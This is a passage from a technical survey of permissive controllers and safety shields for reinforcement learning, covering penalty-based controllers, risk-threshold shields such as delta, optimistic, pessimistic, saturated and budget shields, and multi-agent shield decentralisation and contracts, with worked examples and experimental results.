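Suppose the designer worries about equipment failures. If the robot cannot go straight for a step, it has no safe action on the ledge, but in the hall it can still turn. Bernet and colleagues gave temporary failures as a reason for wanting permissive strategies, but comparing strategies by inclusion does not show that the most permissive one lets the robot enter places where it has only one safe action. The penalty does, because it measures how tightly the strategy restricts the robot along the way. A designer who wants both kinds of freedom could keep the most permissive strategy as the shield and use the penalties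 to steer the robot away from such places.

### Permissive controllers when chance plays a part

*Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) uses penalties in games where chance decides some of the moves. An MDP is the special case with no opponent. Whichever allowed actions the controller takes, it must satisfy a bound on the probability of reaching certain states or on the expected total reward.

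In the running example, a robot moves between four locations while a second robot may get in its way. The first robot must reach its destination in at most 5 moves on average. Going south first takes 3.5 moves on average and going east first takes 5, so the controller can allow both. It has to block only one action, a move north later on. If the limit is 16 moves, the controller can allow every action.

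Permissiveness can be scored with a static or a dynamic penalty. A *static* penalty adds up the weights of the blocked actions over all states. A *dynamic* penalty is the expected total weight of the actions blocked along a play, when the allowed actions and the opponent's moves are chosen to make that total as large as possible, so blocking an action in a rarely visited state adds little to the penalty.

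Static penalties can favor a useless controller, because the penalty covers every state but the safety requirement only has to hold from the starting state. Suppose the car starts at a standstill at d = 10, every action has weight 1, and the crash probability must be 0. A strategy that blocks only accelerating in the starting state has a static penalty of 1. This is the lowest possible, since a strategy that blocks nothing allows a crash, but the car never moves. The most permissive strategy has to block 18 actions in the states the car can reach. If the designer instead requires safety from all 37 winning states, every strategy must block at least the 23 unsafe actions there. The most permissive strategy blocks only those, so it has the lowest static penalty.

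Finding the best controller is NP-hard for both kinds of penalty. Dräger and colleagues prove this with the knapsack problem, which asks whether some selection of items reaches a required total value without exceeding a weight limit. They build an MDP in which choosing which actions to block corresponds to choosing which items to pack. The first move leads at random to a state representing one of the items. Blocking a particular action in that state adds a penalty equal to the item's weight and raises the probability of success in proportion to the item's value.

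In a safety game, whether an action is safe doesn't depend on what the strategy allows elsewhere. With a bound on a probability, the actions allowed in all the states together determine whether the bound holds, so allowing an action in one state may require blocking an action in another. The fast method for total penalties also stops working, because it uses only the worst successor, while an expected value depends on every successor that chance can select.

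A controller can be more permissive if it chooses at random which actions to block. Suppose one action earns 1, another earns nothing, and the controller must earn at least 0.5 on average. Without randomisation, it has to block the second action, for a penalty of 1. If it tosses a coin and blocks the second action only on heads, it meets the requirement with an average penalty of 0.5. But with static penalties, there may be no optimal randomised controller. For example, a controller that must eventually leave a state can block waiting there with an ever smaller probability, so its penalty can get as close to 0 as we like but never reach it.

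To compute controllers with fixed sets, Dräger and colleagues use *mixed integer linear programming*, which optimises a linear quantity when some variables must be whole numbers. A variable y(s, a) is 1 if the controller allows action a in state s, and 0 if it blocks it. Another variable, x(s), stands for the worst expected reward from s, rescaled to stay below 1. For static penalties, the program minimises the total weight of the actions with y(s, a) = 0, under three main conditions:

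- x is at least the required reward in the starting state;
- every controller state has at least one allowed action;
- x(s) ≤ r(s, a) + (expected value of x in the next state) + 1 − y(s, a), for every action a in a controller state s.

If the controller blocks a, the last condition holds automatically, because its right-hand side is at least 1. Opponent states have the same condition without the term 1 − y(s, a). Further conditions exclude false solutions in which play loops without earning anything. As the solver runs, it finds better and better controllers that all meet the requirement, so an engineer can stop it early.

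The researchers tested the method on a PC with a 2.8 GHz processor and 32 GB of memory. The table compares the time to find a single ordinary strategy with the time to find an optimal permissive controller, using Gurobi, the faster overall of their two solvers.

| Task | States | Single strategy | Permissive controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing services on cloud machines | 34,953 | 0.10 s | 4.73 s |
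| Choosing data sources for a phone app | 23,137 | 0.93 s | 47.62 s |
| Managing energy use in a small grid | 62,245 | 5.64 s | 19.40 s |
| Investing in futures | 21,593 | 2.20 s | 208.95 s |
| Forming teams of agents | 96,666 | 0.83 s | 3.84 s |

Permissive controllers took between 3 and 95 times as long to compute. The largest model was the quickest to solve and the smallest was the slowest, so size alone does not predict the time. The number of actions in controller states also matters, because each action adds an integer variable. The other solver, CPLEX, needed at least 184 seconds for the team-forming task and could not solve the investment task within the five-minute limit.

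Some of the resulting controllers were quite permissive. The phone app always had at least two data sources to choose from, in case one failed. The investor had to buy shares immediately, but could then act freely and still expect 90% of the highest achievable profit.

Junges and co-authors (2016) used permissive controllers for MDPs as a safe envelope for reinforcement learning. The agent does not know the costs in advance and learns them by exploring only the actions the controller allows. A single envelope may leave out the best safe policy, so they repeat the process with further envelopes.

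### The width of a time window

In a timed game, a controller can be permissive about when it acts as well as what it does. An ordinary strategy might prescribe an action after exactly 0.5 seconds, which no real machine can do. In *Permissive strategies in timed automata and games*, Bouyer, Fang and Markey (2015) let the controller choose an interval instead, and an opponent picks the exact moment within it. An interval of length l has a penalty of 1/l, so choosing an exact moment has an infinite penalty. The penalties add up until play reaches the goal.

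In one of their examples, a clock starts at 0 and the controller has to act twice. If the second action comes by time 1, play reaches the goal. If it comes between times 1 and 2, play takes a detour that resets the clock, and the controller has to repeat the second action. To avoid the detour, the controller can take the first action within half a unit of time and use the rest of the unit for the second. In the worst case each interval has length 1/2, for a penalty of 2 + 2 = 4. The controller does better by accepting the detour. It gives the first action a whole unit of time, and the second action then has at least another unit. The detour has no time limit and adds no penalty, and the repeated action gets a full unit, so the penalty is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

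With a single clock, a program can compute the lowest penalty in polynomial time, even if the opponent has its own actions. The computation remains difficult for games with more clocks.

This penalty measures how precisely the controller must time its actions, which is not quite the same as how much the strategy forbids. If the rules of the game permit an action only at one exact moment, the penalty is infinite even though the strategy forbids nothing. Bouyer and colleagues suggest that a different score could compare the chosen interval with the longest one available.

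## Is there a most permissive shield when some risk is allowed?

A shield built from a safety game forbids the car to accelerate at d = 7, v = 2. If the car accelerates there, it crashes whenever it slips in at least two of the next three steps, even if it brakes from then on. The probability of this is 2.8% if the car slips in one step out of ten on average, and about three in a million if it slips in one out of a thousand. The shield forbids accelerating in both cases.

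If a model includes occasional sensor and brake failures, the safety game may have no winning strategy, which leaves the shield with no actions to allow. Könighofer and colleagues point out that ignoring such failures is too optimistic, while assuming that the parts always fail is too pessimistic to be useful. The designer can instead set a risk threshold, the largest acceptable probability of ever reaching a bad state. Over an unlimited time, even small risks add up. If every step carries a 0.1% risk, the probability of having reached a bad state passes 63% after 1,000 steps. Könighofer and colleagues therefore often count the risk over only a fixed number of steps, such as the length of a mission.

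A risk threshold of 0 gives the original safety game, which has a most permissive strategy. For a threshold of 5%, a designer would want a shield that allows exactly the policies with a risk of at most 5%, but in general no such shield exists.

### Testing one action at a time

An early proposal came from Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. Let v(s) be the smallest achievable probability of reaching a bad state from state s, and let v(s, a) be the smallest achievable probability after taking action a there. For a number δ between 0 and 1, their *delta-shield* allows a in s if

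δ · v(s, a) ≤ v(s).

The shield allows only the safest actions when δ = 1 and every action when δ = 0. With δ = 0.5, it allows any action whose risk is at most twice the smallest achievable risk. An operator can change δ while the agent runs.

Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on Pac-Man and on simulated warehouse robots. They used observations to estimate how the ghosts and the other robots move. Leaving rewards such as coins out of the safety model made it at least ten orders of magnitude smaller. The shielded agents needed far fewer episodes to learn.

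The safest action always passes the test, so the agent can switch to the safest course at any time. But it doesn't have to, and the risks it takes in different states can add up. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* gives an example with three states in a row. In each of the first two, the agent can choose a risky action, which fails with probability 0.1, or a careful one, which never fails. In the third, the only action fails with probability 0.1. The total risk is 0.1 if the agent is careful twice, 0.19 if it takes one risky action, and 0.271 if it takes two.

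Suppose the threshold is 0.2, so the agent may take one risky action but not two. In each of the first two states, the smallest achievable risk is 0.1, or 0.19 if the agent takes the risky action there. The delta-shield therefore allows both risky actions if δ is at most about 0.53 and blocks both if δ is larger, so no value of δ allows exactly one.

Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the designer's choice with a similar chain of four states. In each state, action A is safe and action B fails with probability 0.1. The risk threshold over the four steps is 0.1, so the agent may take B once. A shield that considers only future risk can allow B in every state, because the agent could take A from then on and keep that risk at 0.1. But an agent that always takes B fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The shield can instead keep track of past actions and allow B only if the agent has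 not taken it before.

### Two rooms

A shield that remembers the past can be most permissive in a chain, where every play passes through the same states. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* proves with a five-state model that memory is not enough when chance can send play in different directions.

The proof compares shields by the policies they leave unchanged. A policy may pick actions at random and may depend on the whole history. At each step, the shield receives the history and the probabilities with which the policy would pick each action, and returns either the same probabilities or different ones. It *allows* a policy if it never changes them. A most permissive shield would need two properties:

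- it is safe, meaning that every policy meets the threshold once the shield has corrected it;
- it allows every policy that already meets the threshold.

For a threshold of 0, the safety-game shield has both properties. Now let the threshold be 0.5. In the starting state, the agent has only one action, which leads to a left room or a right room with equal probability. In either room, the agent can take a harmless action, which leads to a good final state, or a fatal action, which leads to the bad state.

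| Action in the left room | Action in the right room | Risk | Meets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | 0 | Yes |
| Fatal | Harmless | 0.5 | Yes |
| Harmless | Fatal | 0.5 | Yes |
| Fatal | Fatal | 1 | No |

Suppose a shield has both properties. It must allow the policy in the second row, which takes the fatal action in the left room, and the policy in the third row, which takes it in the right room. The policy in the last row takes the fatal action in either room. In each room, the history and the proposed action are the same as under one of the two allowed policies, so the shield allows the action. The shielded agent therefore reaches the bad state with certainty, and the shield is not safe.

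The same argument works for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1. For a threshold of 0.1, let the first step lead straight to the bad state with probability 0.05, to the good state with probability 0.85, and to each room with probability 0.05. A policy then has a risk of 0.1 if it is fatal in one room and 0.15 if it is fatal in both.

A positive threshold applies to all branches together, so whether an action is acceptable in one branch depends on what the agent plans to do in the others. More memory would not help, because a play that enters the left room does not show what the policy would have done in the right one.

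### Assuming the best or the worst

A shield can make an assumption about the branches that play did not take. The *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible there, and the *pessimistic* shield assumes the opposite.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total of the *incurred risk*. At each step, it compares the smallest achievable risk before and after the agent's choice, and adds the increase multiplied by the probability of the history so far:

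incurred risk = Σₖ Pr(hₖ) · (v(sₖ, dₖ) − v(sₖ)).

Here hₖ is the history up to step k, sₖ is the state at that step, and dₖ is the agent's choice, which may be a mixture of actions. The shield allows a choice as long as the total is at most the threshold minus v(s₀), the smallest risk achievable from the initial state.

The pessimistic shield instead starts from the largest possible risk and adds up the *incurred safety*, the amount by which the agent's choices have lowered that risk. It restricts the agent to the safest actions unless the total, including the current choice, is enough to lower the largest possible risk to the threshold.

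In the chain of three states, the risk lies between 0.1 and 0.271. With a threshold of 0.2, the optimistic shield lets the agent add up to 0.1 to the minimum risk, while the pessimistic shield requires it to cut at least 0.071 from the maximum. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin in the first state to choose between the risky and the careful action.

- The smallest achievable risk after this choice is 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.145. The incurred risk is 0.045, so the optimistic shield lets the choice through.
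- The largest possible risk after it is 0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.2305. The incurred safety is 0.0405, so the pessimistic shield blocks the choice.

If the agent is careful for certain in the first state, it incurs 0.081 of safety. The pessimistic shield then lets it take the risky action in the second state, which brings the total risk to 0.19.

In the example with two rooms, the fatal action in either room incurs a risk of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. This is exactly the risk the optimistic shield allows, so it permits the policy that takes the fatal action in both rooms. The pessimistic shield requires 0.5 of safety. It blocks the fatal action in both rooms because that action adds no safety.

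In general, the optimistic shield allows every policy that meets the threshold but is not safe, while the pessimistic shield is safe but blocks some policies that meet the threshold. The optimistic shield does have a weaker form of safety, in that it intervenes as soon as no policy that meets the threshold could have made the choices on the current path. The pessimistic shield has a weaker form of permissiveness, in that it intervenes only while some policy that violates the threshold could have made those choices.

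### Saturated shields

Between these two extremes, a designer can look for a *saturated* shield, which is safe but cannot allow any further policy without breaking the threshold.

The two rooms have infinitely many saturated shields. For each p from 0 to 1, one of them lets the agent take the fatal action with probability at most p in the left room and at most 1 − p in the right room. The largest risk is then 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. None of these shields includes another, because a larger p gives more freedom in one room and less in the other, and the safety requirement does not determine which p to use.

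Saturated shields exist for every MDP and every threshold. By contrast, the car that can wait but must eventually reach the wall has no maximal winning strategy, because a strategy that allowed every finite wait would also allow the car to wait forever.

With a risk threshold, by contrast, the union of a growing sequence of safe shields, each allowing everything the previous one did, is also safe. If the union allowed a policy whose risk exceeds the threshold, the policy would exceed it within some finite number of steps, during which it makes only finitely many choices. Some shield in the sequence would already allow all of these choices, so that shield would be unsafe, which contradicts the assumption. Zorn's lemma, a standard result of set theory, then implies that there is a safe shield that cannot be enlarged without becoming unsafe.

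Zorn's lemma does not provide a method for finding a saturated shield. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* gives an algorithm for getting closer and closer to one, but no general algorithm for computing one.

### Building a shield from a log

The method starts with a log of what an agent has tried to do and a shield that allows only the safest actions. Each log entry contains a history and the agent's choice after it. The method goes through the entries one at a time. It tentatively allows the choice in the entry, calculates the largest risk of any policy the enlarged shield allows, and keeps the change only if this risk is within the threshold.

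Suppose the first two entries in the log for the two rooms are a fatal action in the left room and then a fatal action in the right room. The program accepts the first because allowing it makes the largest risk 0.5. It rejects the second because allowing both would make the largest risk 1. If the entries were in the opposite order, the program would accept the action in the right room and reject the one in the left.

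The order of the log entries therefore matters, and a useless action early in the log can use up risk that the agent needs later. Every intermediate shield is safe and makes the same decisions as some saturated shield on all the entries processed so far.

The log can also grow while the agent is running. An online version blocks a new risky choice the first time, then evaluates it after the episode and may allow it from the next episode on. The threshold applies to each episode separately, so with a threshold of 1%, an agent that trains for 10,000 episodes may fail in about 100 of them.

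The program should update the shield only between episodes, because updating it during play is unsafe. Suppose chance decides which room the agent enters, and the agent would take the fatal action in either one. If it enters the left room, the program checks the fatal action there, finds a largest risk of 0.5, and allows it. The program does the same if the agent enters the right room. Each updated shield is safe on its own, but the agent always gets the one that allows the fatal action in the room it has entered, so it reaches the bad state every time.

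A program can also build a *memoryless* shield, which makes the same decision for every history that ends in the same state and so learns from fewer entries. Unlike the penalty-based controllers for MDPs, it follows what an agent has tried to do instead of optimising a score.

### How much the new shields allow

The researchers tested their shields on four simulated tasks: crossing a slippery corridor beside a pit, two versions of a drone delivery, and managing a device's power so that it serves as many requests as possible before the battery runs out. Each task had three agents. A greedy agent ignored safety, a timid one had learned to prefer safe choices, and the third acted at random. With three thresholds per task, there were 36 combinations.

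The table shows the share of the agent's choices that each shield let through. The additive delta-shield is a variant that compares two risks by their difference instead of their ratio. The log for each shield contained a million steps.

| Task and agent | Threshold | Safety-game shield | Shield from a log | Memoryless shield from a log | Additive delta-shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, greedy | 20% | 20.7% | 65.6% | 23.9% | 100%, but risk 24.0% |
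| Larger drone task, greedy | 20% | 16.0% | 74.3% | 16.0% | 91.5% |
| Corridor, greedy | 10% | 2.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Corridor, greedy | 5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Power, greedy | 5% | 77.1% | 84.8% | 84.4% | 100%, but risk 47.9% |
| Power, timid | 20% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Drone, random | 20% | 72.2% | 72.2% | 81.2% | 83.9% |

The shield built from a finished log allowed more choices than the safety-game shield in 27 of the 36 combinations, though often only slightly more. The greedy drone agent gained much only at the 20% threshold. Its share of allowed choices rose from 20.7% to 21.8% at the 1% threshold and to 25.9% at 5%. The shield built online usually came close to the one built from a finished log, but for the greedy drone agent at 20% it allowed 53.8% of choices.

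In the other nine combinations, using the log brought no gain. The random drone agent probably did not benefit because it rarely repeats a long history, so a decision about one history seldom applies again. The timid power agent had a risk of only 6.3% without a shield, well below the 20% threshold, yet the shield built from a log still blocked some of its choices. A memoryless shield allowed both agents more choices. For the greedy drone, however, memory helped far more than quick generalisation.

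With the additive delta-shield, the agent's risk exceeded the threshold in 12 of the 36 combinations. In the power task the shield blocked nothing, so the greedy agent kept its full risk of 47.9% even when the threshold was 1%. In some other cases it allowed more than the shields from a log and still met the threshold, but a designer could not have counted on this in advance. The original delta-shield was too restrictive. In all four tasks the agent could avoid every risk, so v(s) was 0 along its path. Any positive δ then rules out every risky action, so the shield behaved exactly like the safety-game shield.

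The pessimistic shield allowed almost the same choices as the safety-game shield. The optimistic shield allowed nearly everything in many of the tests. In the corridor, the random agent failed 73% of the time under an optimistic shield with a 5% threshold.

Safety-game shields handled between 2,200 and 2,900 queries per second, including the simulation. Shields built from a log handled 1,600 to 2,300, and online shields 700 to 1,800. Long episodes slow online shields. In the smaller drone task, they handled 2,200 queries per second with 10-step episodes and 300 with 200-step ones.

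The online shield needed 432 MB of additional memory in the smaller drone task, which has 1,859 states, but only 99 MB in the larger one, which has about 87,000. Memory use depends on the variety of histories in the log, so the number of states predicts it poorly.

### Letting the agent declare its risk

A saturated shield can reduce the agent's reward, because it may exclude the best policy that meets the threshold. Suppose the agent in the two rooms earns a large reward for the fatal action on the right and nothing for the one on the left. If the shield allocates all the permitted risk to the left room, it blocks the fatal action on the right, and the agent can't earn the reward.

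Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent divide up the risk itself. They add a number q to the state, the *risk budget*, which is the largest probability of reaching a bad state that the agent may still incur from there. At the start, q equals the threshold. At each step, the agent chooses an action, or a mixture of actions, and also declares a budget for every state that might come next. The shield enforces two conditions:

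- the average of the next budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most q;
- no state receives a budget below the smallest achievable risk from that state.

In the two-room example, the agent starts with q = 0.5 and has to set the budgets before chance picks a room. If it gives the left room 1 and the right room 0, it may take the fatal action on the left but not on the right. It can also do the reverse, or give each room 0.5 and take the fatal action with probability 0.5 in both. It cannot give each room 1, because the average would be 1, above the allowed 0.5. The shield therefore allows exactly the policies that meet the threshold.

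This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, which covers shields that receive only the history and the agent's current choice. Here the shield also receives the agent's declared budget for the branch that play will not take, and it enforces that declaration. An agent that declares 1 for the left room and then enters the right one must take the harmless action. Each division of the budget corresponds to one of the saturated shields for the two rooms, with p for the left room and 1 − p for the right. If the designer fixed the division in advance, the shield would again be an ordinary one that blocks some acceptable policies.

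The budget can also be applied to the car. Suppose the car is at d = 7, v = 2 with a budget of 3%, and slips with probability 0.1. Accelerating takes it to d = 4 with probability 0.9 or d = 3 with probability 0.1. The smallest achievable risks from there are 1% and 19%. Their weighted average is 2.8%, which is within the budget, so the agent may accelerate. With a budget of 1.4%, the agent may toss a fair coin and accelerate only on heads, provided that on tails it brakes and sets the remaining budget to 0.

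Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every memoryless policy in the enlarged model meets the threshold in the original one, both during and after training. If the smallest achievable risks are calculated exactly, the best policy in the enlarged model is also the best policy that meets the threshold. Value iteration, the usual way to calculate these risks, approaches them from below, so it would make the agent look safer than it is. The researchers instead use a variant that gives upper bounds, and the agent loses little reward if these bounds are close to the exact risks.

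Budgets make learning harder. A budget can take any value in an interval, so the enlarged model has infinitely many states, and the agent has to learn how to set budgets as well as how to act. A post-shield can be added to an agent that has already finished training, but such an agent has not learned to set budgets.

Still, the method worked in simulation. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combined it with PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm, in a media streaming task, four grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man with over 100,000 states in its safety model. The shielded agents met risk thresholds between 0.1% and 5% throughout training. They earned more reward than agents trained with two common methods for learning to respect a constraint. In most tasks, they learned slightly more slowly than unshielded agents. They learned much more slowly in two tasks where the agent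 had to get past a field of lava, because the unshielded agents went straight ahead.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

A shield may exceed its risk budget if the probabilities it uses are wrong. Suppose a designer knows only that the car slips between 5% and 15% of the time. If the car accelerates at d = 7, v = 2 and then brakes, the probability of a crash lies between 0.7% and 6.1%. With a budget of 3%, a shield that uses the middle value of 10% would allow the car to accelerate, but the true risk might be about twice the budget.

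In 2026, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extended the budget method to this situation. Their robust shield requires the average of the next budgets to stay within the current budget for every set of probabilities that fits the data. The environment is again an opponent, but it can choose only among these probabilities. In the example, the robust shield does not let the agent accelerate with probability 1 until more data narrow the range.

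If the true probabilities lie within the estimated ranges, every policy the shield allows provably meets the threshold in the real environment. As the ranges narrow, the best return under the shield approaches that of the best policy that meets the threshold. This convergence requires a safety model that distinguishes enough histories, because the best policy might take different risks in situations the shield would otherwise treat as identical. In the experiments, the budgets were chosen with a heuristic rather than left entirely to the agent, which may remove some of the freedom that the theorem guarantees.

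The guarantee contains two probabilities, the risk threshold and the confidence that all the ranges are correct at once. If a model has 1,000 unknown transitions and the designer wants 95% confidence overall, each range needs a confidence of 99.995%. For a slip of two cells that never occurred in 1,000 steps, this raises the upper limit on its probability from 0.37% to about 1.05%.

Collecting the data can be dangerous. The robust shield relies on data from earlier runs or a simulator, whereas *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a shield that improves while the agent explores. The designer needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. A program periodically re-estimates the probabilities and rebuilds the shield.

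This adaptive shield allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for the next h steps with a probability of at least 95%. If no action qualifies, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest. Like the delta-shield, it ignores the risks the agent has already taken, so it does not limit the total risk. Of the three ways tested for estimating the probabilities, only one comes with a guarantee for a finite amount of data. In 5% of the training steps, the agent picks an action at random from the full list, including blocked ones, because a cautious early shield can keep it away from states where more data would show that its actions are safe.

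With the default settings, the final policies violated safety in 8.3% of episodes in an aircraft task and in at most about 4.5% in four other tasks. Assuming the worst about uncertain probabilities did not always make the agent safer. In the aircraft task, the agent quickly gathered data on a mediocre route. That route then looked safer than better routes the agent had hardly tried, and the shield kept the agent on it.

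The number of steps the shield looks ahead made a large difference in two of the tasks. In one, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. In the other, it collected rewards near a gravity well without falling in.

| Steps ahead | Violations, two roads | Violations, gravity well | Reward, gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.61 |
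| 50 | 40.1% | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.24 |

Even a shield with a 75-step horizon let the agent take the dangerous road. Near the gravity well, each increase in the horizon reduced both violations and reward. At 200 steps, the agent was safe in 98.5% of episodes but lost almost all of its reward.

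## What if the shield sees only part of the state, or several agents act at once?

With a risk threshold of 0, a single controller that sees the whole state always has a most permissive shield. If several agents act at the same time without communicating, or if the shield misses some of what happens, there may be no most permissive shield, only several maximal ones, none of which allows everything that another allows.

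### Two robots at a doorway

Two robots face each other across a doorway wide enough for only one. Each can go or wait, and they choose at the same time. If both go, they collide.

A central shield treats the robots as one player that picks a pair of actions. It allows three of the four pairs and forbids only (go, go). The game is then an ordinary safety game, so a most permissive central shield exists. But the robots have to communicate at every step to use it, because whether one may go depends on what the other is about to do.

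Without communication, each robot needs its own list of allowed actions, and every combination of choices from the two lists has to be safe.

| Robot 1 may | Robot 2 may | Pairs allowed | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go or wait | Wait | 2 | Yes |
| Wait | Go or wait | 2 | Yes |
| Go or wait | Go or wait | 4 | No |

The first two rows are both maximal, and neither includes the other. With one controller, combining two strategies that win from every winning state is safe, because each action comes from one of them. With two robots, robot 1 can take "go" from the first row while robot 2 takes "go" from the second, and neither row allows the resulting pair.

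A designer could instead allow an action only if it is safe whatever the other robot does, but then both robots wait forever. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses the same four pairs to show that this cautious rule can remove the best safe policy. This happens if the team gets the most reward when robot 1 goes and robot 2 waits, a policy that the second row of the table also excludes. A designer with a single controller can compute the shield without knowing the rewards, but here the right choice of maximal shield depends on them.

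### Splitting a central shield

In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) split a central shield into one shield per agent. The separate shields must be *Cartesian*, meaning that every combination of individually allowed actions is safe, and *unambiguous*, meaning that each agent can work out the shield's next state without seeing what the others did.

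The second condition can fail even if the first holds. Suppose several agents each control a valve and can see the water flow through every valve, but not the other valves' settings. An open valve may have no water flowing through it, so an agent that sees no flow cannot tell whether another agent's valve is open or closed. It therefore cannot keep track of a shield whose next state depends on that valve's setting.

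For each state of the central shield and each observation, the algorithm builds the lists as follows.

1. It picks any joint action that the central shield allows.
2. It tries each agent's other actions one at a time. It adds an action if all the new combinations are safe and leave the next state unambiguous.

Suppose the algorithm starts from (wait, wait) at the doorway. If it tries robot 1 first, it adds "go" to robot 1's list and then has to reject "go" for robot 2, so robot 1 has the right of way. Trying robot 2 first gives robot 2 the right of way instead. The final lists for each state are maximal because the lists only grow, so an action that fails the test would also fail it later. The starting action and the order in which the algorithm tries actions determine which maximal lists it finds.

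If the central shield is Cartesian and unambiguous, the separate shields are maximally permissive. For other central shields, Melcer and colleagues guarantee only that the separate shields allow at least as much as prescribing one joint action per state. They note that finding a decentralised shield without starting from a central one may be undecidable.

They tested the method on two robots that must not collide on a grid. Each robot has five actions, so there are 25 pairs of actions. The central shield allowed 23.30 pairs on average, and the separate shields allowed 22.07. Computing the central shield took about five minutes, and splitting it took less than 30 seconds. The average makes the loss look somewhat smaller than it is, because it counts all shield states equally. The separate shields are stricter mainly when the robots are close together, which may be when freedom matters most.

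In a second task, two particles with momentum had to move past each other without colliding or drifting too far apart. The table shows average returns for some of the tests and the number of safety violations by unshielded agents in 100 test episodes; shielded agents had none.

| Task | Central shield | Separate shields | No shield | Violations, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid map "SUNY", fixed start | 83.3 | 86.6 | 86.2 | 0 |
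| Grid map "Pentagon", fixed start | 89.0 | 82.0 | 89.7 | 4.8 |
| Particles, positions and speeds visible, random start | 94.6 | 94.6 | 93.7 | 2.8 |
| Particles, only positions visible, random start | 70.8 | 80.5 | 33.2 | 115.7 |

On the grids, neither kind of shield was consistently better. In the last row, the separate shields did better although they allow less, perhaps because the agents had fewer actions to explore.

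Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2025), in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, drop the central shield and the model, and train neural networks on observed violations instead. Each agent i has a network that gives its own action aᵢ in state s a score Fᵢ(s, aᵢ) between 0 and 1, and the agent may take any action that scores above a threshold such as 0.5. The predicted safety of a joint action a is

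F(s, a) = max(D(s, a), minᵢ Fᵢ(s, aᵢ)),

where D is another learned function. Training pushes F towards 1 for safe joint actions and close to 0 for unsafe ones. At the doorway, F is low for (go, go) only if at least one robot's score for going is low, so training has to settle which robot yields. D can still give (wait, go) and (go, wait) a high value. The learned shields greatly reduced violations but cannot guarantee safety, and the method assumes that every state has a safe joint action.

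### Building the shields separately

Splitting a central shield requires computing it first, and its size tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents. Even for two robots on a grid, the synthesis tool produced a shield with 71,130 states before Melcer and colleagues removed duplicates and unreachable states. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) instead divides the state space into regions, each with its own shield, which agents join or leave at the region's border. Brorholt and colleagues point out that this saves little unless agents rarely meet.

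Their own method gives each agent a local shield, computed on only the variables the agent can see. The local shield counts an observation as safe only if every full state that fits it is safe. At the doorway, this rule alone would make both robots wait, so the designer also writes a guarantee for each agent and puts the agents in order. An agent's shield may rely only on the guarantees of agents earlier in the order. If robot 1 comes first and its shield guarantees that it waits, robot 2's shield can let robot 2 go.

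Their main example is a line of ten cars. The environment drives the front car, and each of the other nine has to keep its gap to the car ahead between 0 and 200 metres, observing that gap and the speeds of both cars. Without guarantees, only the rearmost car has a local shield, because any other car could be hit from behind, and a damaged car stands still and cannot control its distance to the car ahead. The designer therefore builds each car's shield on the assumption that the car behind will not hit it, which the shield of the car behind ensures.

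Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a central shield for three cars but stopped after 12 hours, when the computation was less than 3% complete. When they reduced the largest permitted gap to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the local ones took 3 seconds. For the full gap, one local shield took 6.5 seconds to compute, and all nine cars could use copies of it.

Brorholt and colleagues did not measure how much permissiveness this gives up. A central shield could let a car keep its speed close behind another car as long as that car keeps its speed too, whereas a local shield has to guard against the car ahead braking.

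The local shields also let the cars be trained one at a time. Because no car gets hit from behind, each car's situation depends only on the traffic ahead, so training can start at the front and work backwards. Each run was scored by the sum of the gaps over 100 seconds, with lower scores being better.

| Method | Cost, ten cars |
|---|---|
| Random choices under local shields | 71,871 on average |
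| One car at a time, under local shields | 26,435 at best |
| Standard multi-agent learning, no shield | 16,854 at best |

A single policy that controlled all nine cars under the same shields was barely better than random, probably because it had too many combinations to learn. The best unshielded policy had the lowest cost because its cars drove very close together and risked a crash. In a second task, a chemical plant with ten storage units, the local shields took less than a second to compute. Training one unit at a time gave a cost of 172, compared with 292 for a single policy and 291 without shields.

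### Contracts that run both ways

Ordering the agents doesn't suit every task, because two agents may each need a guarantee from the other. Adalat and colleagues therefore check all the guarantees together, as a *contract*, by adapting the procedure that deletes losing states. A state remains only if each agent has a non-empty list of actions such that every combination of listed actions leads to a remaining state and no agent breaks its guarantee. If the starting state remains and the guarantees together imply the safety requirement, the contract is sound, even if each guarantee relies on the others.

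In one of their tasks, a runner has to pass through two doors, each of which stays open only while another agent stands on a plate. Until the runner reaches the goal, it must always have a way back. If the agents on the plates may step off at any time, the runner cannot safely enter either door. The contract requires them to stay on until the runner has reached the goal, so the runner's shield can let it through.

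A program searches for contracts before learning starts. In the largest tasks, it considered up to 12,001 candidates and found up to 390 sound ones. During training, a second program tries different contracts for blocks of episodes, switching only between episodes, and increasingly uses those that bring the team more reward. At the doorway, the rewards would then determine which robot has the right of way. Adalat and colleagues prove that the best safe return remains achievable if at least one contract in the collection allows a best safe policy, but they do not prove that the learner will find it.

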